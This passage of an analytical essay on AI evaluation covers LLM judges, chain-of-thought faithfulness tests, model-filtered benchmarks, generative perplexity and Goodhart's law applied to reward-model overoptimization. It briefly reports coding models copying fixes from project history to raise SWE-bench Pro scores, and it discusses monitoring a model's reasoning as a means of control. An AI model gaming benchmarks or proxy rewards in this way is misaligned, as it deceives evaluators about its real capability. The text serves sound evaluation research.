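The rubber stamp helps explain why. It provides no information, yet it agrees with the truth in a share b of cases. If A is no higher than b, the best guess about an answer after reading the judge's verdict is still wrong at least 1 − b of the time. Let r be the probability that an answer is correct, given the verdict. The remaining uncertainty, r(1 − r), is at least half the smaller of r and 1 − r, so it averages at least (1 − b)/2. Without the judge, the uncertainty is b(1 − b). The judge therefore leaves at least 1/(2b) of the uncertainty,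 which limits the factor to 2b. For a model with an 80% success rate, the limit is 1.6, slightly stricter than the theorem's general limit of 2.

Estimating a 90% success rate to within 2 points takes about 860 human labels. Using the judge in the table would reduce this to about 740, and using the best judge that meets the theorem's condition would reduce it to 480. Evaluators also have to collect new labels for each new model, because the judge's average error may differ from one model to the next.

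The theorem's condition differs slightly from the judge being weaker than the model. A equals the judge's own accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but it can be higher on multiple-choice questions, because a judge that picks the wrong option may still correctly reject a different wrong option. The theorem also assumes that answers are marked right or wrong, that samples are random, and that the correction is right on average and doesn't model how the judge's reliability varies with the question.

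Dorner and colleagues then calculated the largest possible factor for real judges and models. On MMLU, it stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Most values were well below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six models, the factor came close to 2 in some cases but never reached it.

Dorner and colleagues got slightly better results when they captured the judge's uncertainty, using the probability Llama 3.1 405B assigned to a model's answer instead of the option it chose. The factor rose for every model, but it stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

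In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of the same human labels. They estimate a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and use the labels to rule out implausible error rates. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate less erratic. When they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best competing method, which is equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels at best. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover biased estimates, so the two results are compatible, and neither suggests that human labels are becoming unnecessary.

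All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that two correction methods gave better results on average than a small set of expert labels alone, but noted that expert labels can be unreliable too. This matters more as models improve, because people may struggle to check a very strong model's work.

### Replacing the judge

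Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one can change scores even if the answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges. They kept the answers fixed and checked how well each judge's verdicts matched the labels in four datasets.

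A newer or larger judge is not always better for a particular task. On LLMBar, whose 419 pairs include many bad answers that look appealing, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 to 62% for the next size and 68% for the largest. On PandaLM, which covers a broader range of instructions, the smallest scored 78% and the largest 77%. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a clear difference.

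An evaluator who changes judges needs a way to compare the old scores with the new ones. This is easier than after a change of questions, because the new judge can grade the old models' saved answers without rerunning the models. The evaluator can then see how much of a change in scores came from the judge.

A panel of judges is another option, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly, the errors had a correlation of about 0.7 for MiniMax models and over 0.94 for Qwen3 on LLMBar. Under their statistical model, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the majority's accuracy in this example to about 76%, barely above a single judge's 75%. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would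 have been with independent errors.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate. When a weak judge debated a stronger one, final accuracy was up to 32 points higher than in the first round. But their program counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and didn't record how often this happened. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from better formatting in later rounds.

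### Judges that repeat the same mistake

Judges can look trustworthy because they are consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of answer pairs. The sets were MT-Bench, which records human preferences; RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one; and JudgeBench, whose labels record whether answers are objectively correct.

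Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, meaning it almost always repeated its verdict when given the same pair again. But it was the judge most affected by position. Across pairs shown in both orders, its share of verdicts for the first position was 19 points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. The high reliability isn't surprising, because Norman and colleagues ran every judge at the setting that minimises randomness. It also doesn't rule out position bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable at any setting.

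The judges' scores also depended heavily on the test. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, they agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, while their scores on JudgeBench ranged from 65% to 96%. GPT-4o fell from 83% on MT-Bench to 67% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to twentieth. An evaluator who had checked these judges only on preferences might have missed how poorly some of them identified correct answers.

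Norman and colleagues emphasise a different result, a gap of 34 to 41 points between agreement on MT-Bench and *Cohen's κ*, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If chance agreement is one in three, as they suggest, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement should give a κ of about 0.77, but they report 0.51. The remaining difference probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and κ appears to include. The comparison between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is stronger evidence that a judge's validity depends on what it has to judge.

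Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the conditions comparable. Some judges might do better with reasoning on.

### When length is also a sign of quality

Judges may also reward long answers, and this preference is harder to correct for than position. People often write more because they have more to say, so a length penalty may also penalise useful detail.

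Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone cannot separate the two explanations. They start with this model, in which position has its own term that I leave out:

P(a beats b) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b))

σ is the logistic curve, θ is an answer's quality, x is its length or amount of elaboration, and c is the judge's bias towards it. Now add δx to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c. The two changes cancel, so every predicted win rate stays the same. If long answers beat short ones 73% of the time, they could be one unit better, or they could be equally good and benefit from one unit of bias. More comparisons can't settle it. In tests with real judges, Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons and learned exactly nothing more about c.

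A statistical program will still produce an answer, but only because it starts with assumptions about how to divide the credit between quality and length. Usually it assumes the two are unrelated. This was roughly true of the 30-answer sets that Xu and colleagues built from true and false statements, with or without empty elaboration. When GPT-4o-mini judged those sets, the standard ranking found 56% of the five best answers, and the ranking corrected for length found 76%. But on SummEval, a set of summaries that people scored higher when they were longer, the same correction reduced the share of best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

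Xu and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to write a short and a long version of the same content, so that any difference in win rate must come from the presentation. The other is to check the correction against some trusted labels before using it. In tests with at least ten labels, this check never enabled the correction where length was a real sign of quality. But even with 40 labels, it enabled the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

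Strong judges may not need the correction. The leading models that Xu and colleagues tested already found all five of the best answers, although some of them judged only one to three sets. Norman and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-4o-mini. In Xu and colleagues' test, however, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini rewarded authoritative-sounding elaboration but penalised obvious padding, so a low correlation with length doesn't rule out a bias towards answers that merely sound thorough.

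### Where judges work well

The main reason to use a language model as a judge is cost. Evaluating one of Xu and colleagues' 30-answer sets with a cheap model cost about $0.014. A developer comparing hundreds of versions of a model could not pay people to read every answer, and an imperfect judge is often good enough to discard the worst versions.

Judges are also more reliable when the differences between models are large. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of every model's answers, its bias can't exceed 1 − r in either direction. With 95% agreement and enough answers, it will correctly order any two models more than 10 points apart. Such a judge can tell a poor model from a good one, but it can't reliably rank leading models that differ by a point or two.

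The limit on label savings also rises when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a hard sudoku. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is 1 or less, it can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 2/ε. For a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 20 instead of 2, even if the judge couldn't have produced the answers itself.

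Many tasks have parts that are easy to check. A judge can compare a summary's figures with the source or confirm that a report covers every point in a rubric. It may be much harder to tell whether a research plan will work or a novel argument is sound, and stronger models are increasingly likely to attempt such work.

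## Scores whose yardstick is made from models' own outputs

Evaluators compute some scores by comparing two outputs from the same model, or by using other models of the period as the standard, without an answer key, human reference or separate judge. This is inexpensive, but the standard changes when the models do. If a score changes from one year to the next, we can't tell whether the capability or the standard changed.

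### Taking away the reasoning

Models often write a chain of thought before they answer, and people would like to read it to learn how the model reached its answer. That works only if the text is *faithful*, meaning it accurately describes the process behind the answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. In one common test, the model answers a question twice, once with reasoning and once without. If the answers match, the reasoning apparently made no difference, and researchers count this as a sign of unfaithfulness.

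Both answers come from the model under test, however, and an accurate model will often give the same answer twice because it is right both times. Suppose a question has k options. The model is right with probability a without reasoning and b with it, the two answers are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. Then:

P(same answer) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

The first term covers cases where both answers are right, and the second covers cases where the model makes the same mistake twice. With four options and equal accuracy in both conditions, the results are:

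| Accuracy | Right both times | Same mistake twice | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| 80% | 64% | 1% | 65% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

A model that is right 95% of the time repeats its answer in 90% of cases, while one that is right half the time does so in 33%. The stronger model looks much less faithful, though they differ only in accuracy. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes repeated answers even more common. A model that always solves half of the questions and guesses on the rest is right 62.5% of the time and repeats its answer at the same rate. If every question were equally hard for it, a model with that accuracy would repeat its answer 44% of the time.

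Part of the trend may still be real. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down doesn't need its written reasoning, which matters to anyone who hopes to control the model by monitoring that text. But unnecessary reasoning can still be accurate. An adult who works out 7 × 8 on paper already knows the answer is 56, and the working may still be a fair account of why.

### The early evidence

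Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the test and several related ones in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with dots, then checked how the answers changed. They used eight multiple-choice tasks, and their main model had 175 billion parameters. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

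Differences in accuracy alone would produce much of that contrast. The model scored 96% on ARC Easy with or without reasoning, so two independent answers would differ about 8% of the time. On AQuA, which has five options per question, it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so independent answers would differ 78% of the time. Across all eight tasks, the correlation between accuracy without reasoning and the measured effect of cutting the reasoning short works out at −0.94.

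Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models got larger and as the sums got easier. The researchers concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, but acknowledged having no independent way to find out how the models actually reached their answers.

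Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. At first they found that accuracy accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the share of repeated answers (R² = 0.025). One reason was that some weak models chose the same letter whatever the question, so they repeated their answers as often as strong models did.

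To correct for this, they asked each question twice without reasoning, shuffled the options the second time, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided the original score by this figure:

normalised score = share of answers repeated with and without reasoning / share of letters repeated after shuffling

After this correction, R² rose to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues cautioned against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness because it was so strongly linked to accuracy.

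The correction may cause some of that link. A model that always picks A repeats its letter 100% of the time in both tests, so its normalised score is 1. A model with no favourite letter follows the content of the options, so after a random shuffle it picks the same letter only a quarter of the time. If that model is right 95% of the time, as in the table above, its normalised score is 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. The published formula therefore gives a strong model a high score almost automatically. The worked example still supports the warning, because the problem exists even without the correction.

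Researchers also can't tell from a correlation with accuracy whether the metric is wrong, because more accurate models may really give less faithful accounts of their reasoning. To find out, they need a measure of faithfulness that doesn't come from the same calculation.

### Checking the metric against human labels

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. In this benchmark, annotators judged whether about 1,300 pieces of reasoning from four models were faithful. The metric they tested is a descendant of the removal test. It removes one step at a time and measures how far the probability of the model's original answer moves:

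score = average over steps of | P(answer given all steps) − P(answer given all steps but one) |

A high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on the steps.

They summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that the metric puts a randomly chosen faithful example and a randomly chosen unfaithful one in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The step-removal metric scored 0.348, so it put about 65% of the pairs in the wrong order.

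The average scores show where this happened.

| | Annotators judged the reasoning faithful | Annotators judged it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Faithful reasoning behind correct answers scored by far the lowest. The AUROC was 0.333 among correct answers and, among wrong answers, 0.470, which is not clearly different from chance.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that when a model has really solved a problem, it can work out a missing step again, so removing the step hardly affects its answer. A model that has written a justification for an answer it got some other way may be unable to fill the gap. The metric then gives the justification a higher score because it is fragile. If this is right, the bias should get worse as models improve, since stronger models can fill more gaps, but the study didn't test that.

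The result also shows that comparing correct answers with other correct answers isn't enough. A model may get one question right by luck but would get another right every time. Both answers count as correct, but only the second is likely to stay correct when a step is removed.

Reversing the metric would raise its AUROC to about 0.65. Knowing only whether each answer was wrong, one could reach 0.696, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored higher than both, at 0.782 overall, without seeing the answer key, although it scored 0.830 on correct answers and only 0.679 on wrong ones.

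The step-removal scores cover only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and may have been more suspicious of the reasoning behind wrong ones. That could explain why the labels are related to correctness, but it less readily explains the reversal among correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a separate experiment with planted hints. But they point out that the genuine examples in that experiment came from problems the model could already solve, so their explanation would predict the reversal there anyway.

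### Borrowing an outside model

Another way to avoid the circularity is to use a different model. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, show the reasoning to an outside reference model and measure how uncertain that model is about the answer. If the reasoning contains what is needed to reach the answer, the uncertainty should be low. The evaluated model's own ability to solve the question is no longer a direct part of the calculation.

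They checked this and other metrics on two models, using questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer. Four judge models decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%, so the metrics should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The outside model's uncertainty ranked the two correctly, as did two gradient-based metrics, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the question or the reasoning.

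One version of the removal test ranked the models in the wrong order. It measured how much the evaluated model's own answer probabilities shifted when its reasoning was removed, and the shift was smaller for the more faithful model.

Using an outside model as the reference doesn't fix the removal test either. Jia and colleagues explain that if the reference model can solve the question unaided, taking the reasoning away will hardly change its answer, even if the evaluated model relied on that reasoning completely. If the reference model can't solve the question, it may rely heavily on reasoning that the evaluated model made up after reaching its answer. The score therefore depends on the reference model's ability, and switching to a stronger one could make every evaluated model look less faithful.

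The uncertainty measure avoids that problem but tests something weaker, whether the answer can be recovered from the reasoning. This is easy if the last line gives the answer, and Lanham and colleagues noted that their model almost always gave it in its final steps. The check also involved only two models, which a useless metric would have had an even chance of ranking correctly, so it gives modest support at best.

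More capable models may cause a further problem because they are often nearly certain of their answers. Another of Jia and colleagues' metrics compares the model's answer probabilities with and without direct access to the question. They found that it became erratic when those probabilities were close to 0 or 1, with its value depending heavily on how certain the model was. They therefore preferred the gradient metrics, but these require access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

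### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark builders can also use models' outputs to choose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, is a collection of very hard questions by experts in many fields. Several leading models attempted each question before it went to human reviewers, and the organisers rejected it if the models did too well, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

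This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions that those models got wrong by chance. Suppose model A cannot solve half of 1,000 candidate questions and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. It would score 25% on the whole pool. The organisers give it one attempt and keep the 750 questions it fails, which are the 500 it cannot solve and 250 it missed by bad luck. If A tries these 750 again, it should solve half of the 250, or 125, and score 17%.

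Suppose model B is as able as A but struggles with an unrelated half of the questions. The filter didn't select for B's failures, so B still scores 25%. B appears 8 points better than A, although the two would tie on the full pool. The same thing can happen when a new model is released after the filtering, so the first gains on such a benchmark are partly an effect of how the questions were selected.

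The effect can raise a model's score only to about what it would have scored on the original pool, which happens when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the filter models. If later models score well above that level, they must be solving questions that were difficult for the earlier ones. The organisers could measure the difference by keeping a random sample of rejected questions and testing every model on those too. They could also rerun the filter models to see how many of their failures were due to chance.

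The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that solves such a question is still marked wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the filter model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so 21% of the questions that survive the filter are faulty. If a better model solves 95% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 51%. The same effect raised the share of faults in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers can remove some of the faulty questions, but these make up a larger share of what they review each time the filter models improve.

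A low score at launch is therefore weak evidence of how hard the questions are for people. If the organisers built a new edition using today's models as the filter, those models would score badly on it by design. Difficulty ratings calculated from models' pass rates also depend on which models are chosen.

### Text that another model finds predictable

Researchers sometimes judge the quality of one model's writing by the probabilities another model assigns to it. The usual measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model faces at each new token. Perplexity ordinarily measures how well a model predicts a fixed set of human texts, and a lower figure means better predictions.

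*Diffusion language models* start with noise or blanks and refine many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, so researchers usually can't calculate the exact probability that such a model would produce a given text. Instead, they have the model write some texts and measure how predictable those texts are to a second model, typically GPT-2 Large, which dates from 2019. The result is called *generative perplexity*.

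Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what goes wrong when the roles are reversed. If G is the model that writes and R is the one that scores, the logarithm of generative perplexity is proportional to:

H(G) + D(G‖R)

H(G) is the variety of G's output, and D(G‖R) is how much G's distribution of texts differs from R's. In ordinary perplexity, the first term is the variety of the human texts, which is the same for every model. Here it depends on the model, so a model can lower its score by writing less varied text.

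Suppose the scoring model R gives probability 50% to one text and 25% to each of two others. A generator that reproduces these proportions perfectly has an average surprisal of 1.5 bits per text under R. A generator that always writes the first text averages 1 bit, so it gets a better score than a perfect copy of R.

To show that this matters in practice, Franca and Tong built four generators that need no training and write nonsense. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text in order of frequency, then starts again. They compared its output with real text and text from trained models.

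| Source | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Similarity to real text (1 is best) | Rating by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 1.000 | 2553 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 0.307 | 1691 |
| Periodic-400 (nonsense) | 19.6 | 0.004 | 679 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 0.896 | 2026 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 0.925 | 1681 |

The similarity column uses MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, and the ratings come from pairwise comparisons, as in chess. The word list scores better than Plaid on generative perplexity, and much better than the ordinary model. Each of the list's texts is 1,024 tokens long, so the list repeats about two and a half times, and the scoring model can probably predict the repeats once it has seen the full list. On a second collection of shorter texts, a similar list scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9 and the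 best trained model 72.1.

Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each text as a safeguard, but Periodic-400's output scores higher on this measure than real text. Periodic-400 also produces the same text every time, and measuring each text separately can't reveal this.

Generative perplexity is particularly misleading when models get close to human text. Franca and Tong increased the number of steps that two diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B, spent refining each text. Both models eventually got lower generative perplexity than real text, while their output moved further from real text by another measure, so a lower score was no longer an improvement. A writer much better than GPT-2 might also score worse for choosing words that GPT-2 didn't expect.

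Judging the texts directly works better, but it doesn't detect a lack of variety. Three of the four judge models that Franca and Tong tried ranked all the nonsense generators below every trained model. Nine people also compared 35-word text openings, and their ratings of the trained models agreed fairly well with those of the best judge (a rank correlation of 0.67). However, a model that wrote one excellent text over and over would win nearly all such comparisons. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting judges' ratings together with measures of variety and several comparisons with real text. This leaves no single winner, because on each collection of texts, four different generators came first on at least one of the comparisons with real text.

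### What helps, and what it costs

Researchers can test faithfulness by supplying their own point of comparison. Anthropic describes a test in which researchers slip a hint about the answer into a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. Because they know the hint, they don't have to infer everything from the model's own answers. But the test covers only influences that researchers thought to plant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same limit in other tests with a known right answer, which remain tied to particular tasks and constructions.

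A model's accuracy can also affect its score on a hint test. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. When they gave the model one new attempt at each of these problems without the hint, it solved 59% of them. Many of the switches might therefore have happened without the hint, and a stronger model would correct itself even more often. Hinting at a particular wrong answer reduces this problem, because a model is unlikely to choose that answer by chance. But it may also leave fewer cases to study, since a strong model has less reason to follow a bad hint.

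A simple control for the removal test is to run the model twice without reasoning, at the same settings, and count how often the two answers agree. In the worked example, the model that is right 95% of the time would agree with itself in 90% of cases, the same rate as when one of the answers comes with reasoning. The model that is right half the time would agree with itself in 33% of cases in both tests. The difference between the two rates is zero for both models, so the stronger one no longer looks less faithful. The control roughly doubles the number of answers the evaluator has to generate, and the comparison is less precise for very accurate models because their answers rarely change.

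Separating correct answers from wrong ones also helps, but it leaves few examples to compare. FaithCoT-Bench has 789 labelled examples with correct answers. Annotators judged 107 of them unfaithful, and only 26 of those 107 came from Llama 3.1 8B. Matching examples by how reliably the model solves each question would be a stricter control, but it would leave even fewer examples.

Human labels are the most independent check of the three, and the hardest to obtain. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) cautions that they are useful only if people can tell from the text whether it reflects the model's internal reasoning. A fluent justification may look just like one that does. Mistakes in handling the labels can also reverse a result. Until July 2026, the documentation for FaithCoT-Bench reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who followed it would have swapped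 the two groups. Angdembay and colleagues noticed this by comparing the codes with the answers. The labels would also have to be extended to stronger models, whose reasoning is likely to be harder for annotators to judge.

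## What happens when a score becomes a target

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, decide what to train next and advertise the result. According to Goodhart's law, a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, tends to become a less accurate measure when people use it as a target. This can happen even when a benchmark's answer key is perfect and models still score well below the maximum.

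### From monetary policy to four mechanisms

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. He warned that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities rely on it to control the economy. For example, a central bank might notice that inflation usually follows growth in one measure of the money supply. If it then restricts that kind of money, banks and their customers may switch to kinds of credit that the measure leaves out, and the relationship breaks down.

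*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the better-known wording of Goodhart's law to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is blunter than Goodhart's, but neither explains why the measure fails. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms for this failure, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

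*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because even a good proxy measures its goal imperfectly. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on the same 100 questions, the version with the top score leads by luck, and its score overstates its ability.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where people checked the proxy. Among answers of ordinary length, longer ones may well be better, so the scores of a judge model that favours length match human ratings. Once models write ten-page answers to simple questions, the same preference rewards bad answers.

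*Causal* Goodhart happens when a third factor raises both the proxy and the goal, so raising the proxy alone does not improve the goal. Careful training might make a model both more accurate and more likely to cite sources. If a developer only trains a model to add citations, a judge may give it a higher score even though its answers are no more accurate.

*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when a person or a system tries to game the proxy. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, some coding models copied fixes from a project's edit history, which raised their scores without showing that they could repair the code.

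### Why the top scorer is usually worse than it looks

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Let a model's score be S = C + E, where C is its capability and E is an error that averages zero and is independent of C. Assume that both follow normal distributions across the models in a comparison, with standard deviations σ_C and σ_E. The best estimate of capability from the score is then a straight line with slope Cov(C, S)/Var(S). Because the error is independent of capability, Cov(C, S) is just σ_C², and Var(S) is σ_C² + σ_E². If μ is the average capability:

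expected C = μ + (S − μ) × σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_E²)

The fraction is the share of a model's lead over the average that we should expect to be real. The rest should disappear on a fresh test. This effect is called regression toward the mean. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula and show that it is also nearly right for other error distributions if the errors are small and bounded.

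In the table, the error spread (σ_E) stays at 0.5 and only the spread of capability changes. I added the chance that the higher of two scores belongs to the better model.

| Spread of capability | Share of a score advantage that is real | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 65% |

As leading models converge, the spread of capability shrinks but the test's error stays the same, so the top score overstates the winner's capability by more. With ten models, the average overstatement is 0.34 when the spread is 1 and 0.54 when the spread is 0.5. For the same reason, translation metrics correlated less with human ratings among the best systems.

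Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision if the score is all we know, because expected capability always rises with the score in this model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, since we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to mark down a high score. But this requires knowing the spreads of both capability and error. A simpler remedy is to give the winner a new test and report only the new score. This removes the boost from luck, but not from errors that repeat, such as an advantage on multiple-choice questions when the new test is also multiple choice.

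### When harder selection helps and when it hurts

The formula also assumes that very large errors almost never happen. Normal distributions have *light tails*, so values quickly become extremely rare as they get further from the average. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as the sizes of cities, extreme values are still uncommon but much less rare.

Benchmark errors could easily be heavy-tailed, with most scores off by a point and a few off by thirty. Suppose 100 models have an average capability of 60, with a standard deviation of 5. Their scores are off by about one point, except that one model of average capability was trained on the answers and gains 30 points. The ten highest scorers have an average capability of about 68, because nine of them are among the most capable models. But the single highest scorer is almost certainly the model trained on the answers, so selecting only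 the top scorer gives an expected capability of about 60, the same as picking a model at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses Goodhart's law mathematically, assuming that a score is the sum of the goal and an independent error. Majka and El-Mhamdi then allowed the error to depend on the goal. They model optimisation as keeping only candidates that score above a threshold and raising the threshold without limit, and distinguish four outcomes.

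| Outcome | What happens to the goal as the threshold rises | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It approaches its maximum, and the score still predicts it | Goal has heavy tails, error has light tails, and the two are independent |
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, but among the top candidates the score no longer predicts it | Goal and error are normal, whether or not they are independent, and the goal varies more |
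| Weak | It stops short of its maximum | Goal has light tails, error has heavy tails, and the two are independent |
| Strong | It falls towards its minimum | Goal has light tails, error has heavy tails, and the largest errors come with the lowest goals |

If both tails are heavy and the two are independent, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Further optimisation is useful in the first two rows and harmful in the last. In the weak case, it eventually becomes useless and can do harm before then. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example with a goal between 0 and 1 and an error with a very heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then falls back to its value under random choice. They call this case strong because the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top candidates, whereas the 2025 definitions are based on the value of the goal itself.

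The condition on variance in the benign row matters. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal changes in proportion to the threshold, by a factor of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, this factor is the 0.8 in the previous table. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores go with worse results. The score would then be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and a competent evaluator would probably notice. The strong case in the table is harder to spot, but it comes from one example that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed by drawing larger errors for candidates with a lower goal. In that example, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the results get.

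How selective an evaluator can safely be depends heavily on whether the error in the score is heavy-tailed or normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the error is heavy-tailed and the score and goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the error is normal, their rule of thumb would allow an evaluator to select as few as about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. An evaluator who knows only the correlation can't tell which case applies.

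They also simulated 100,000 versions of a content recommender. The score used to choose between versions underestimated how much people's past viewing would shape what they wanted next. Across all versions, the score correlated fairly well with the true goal, at 0.8. The best version reached 56,539 on the true goal, but the version with the highest score reached only 986.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from these results that nobody can know in advance where optimisation turns harmful, and that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. The first claim seems right for anyone who can't observe the goal. The second goes well beyond the mathematics, which shows that harmful cases exist but not that they are common. Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for empirical work on how often real proxies have heavy tails. Benchmarks also differ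 from the theory because their scores have a maximum and because developers modify their models instead of choosing from a fixed pool. These differences could help or hurt.

### Optimising against a reward model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, which makes an automated metric the direct target of training.

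Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised against a proxy score before the results get worse. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

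They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the training changes the model itself. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

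best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

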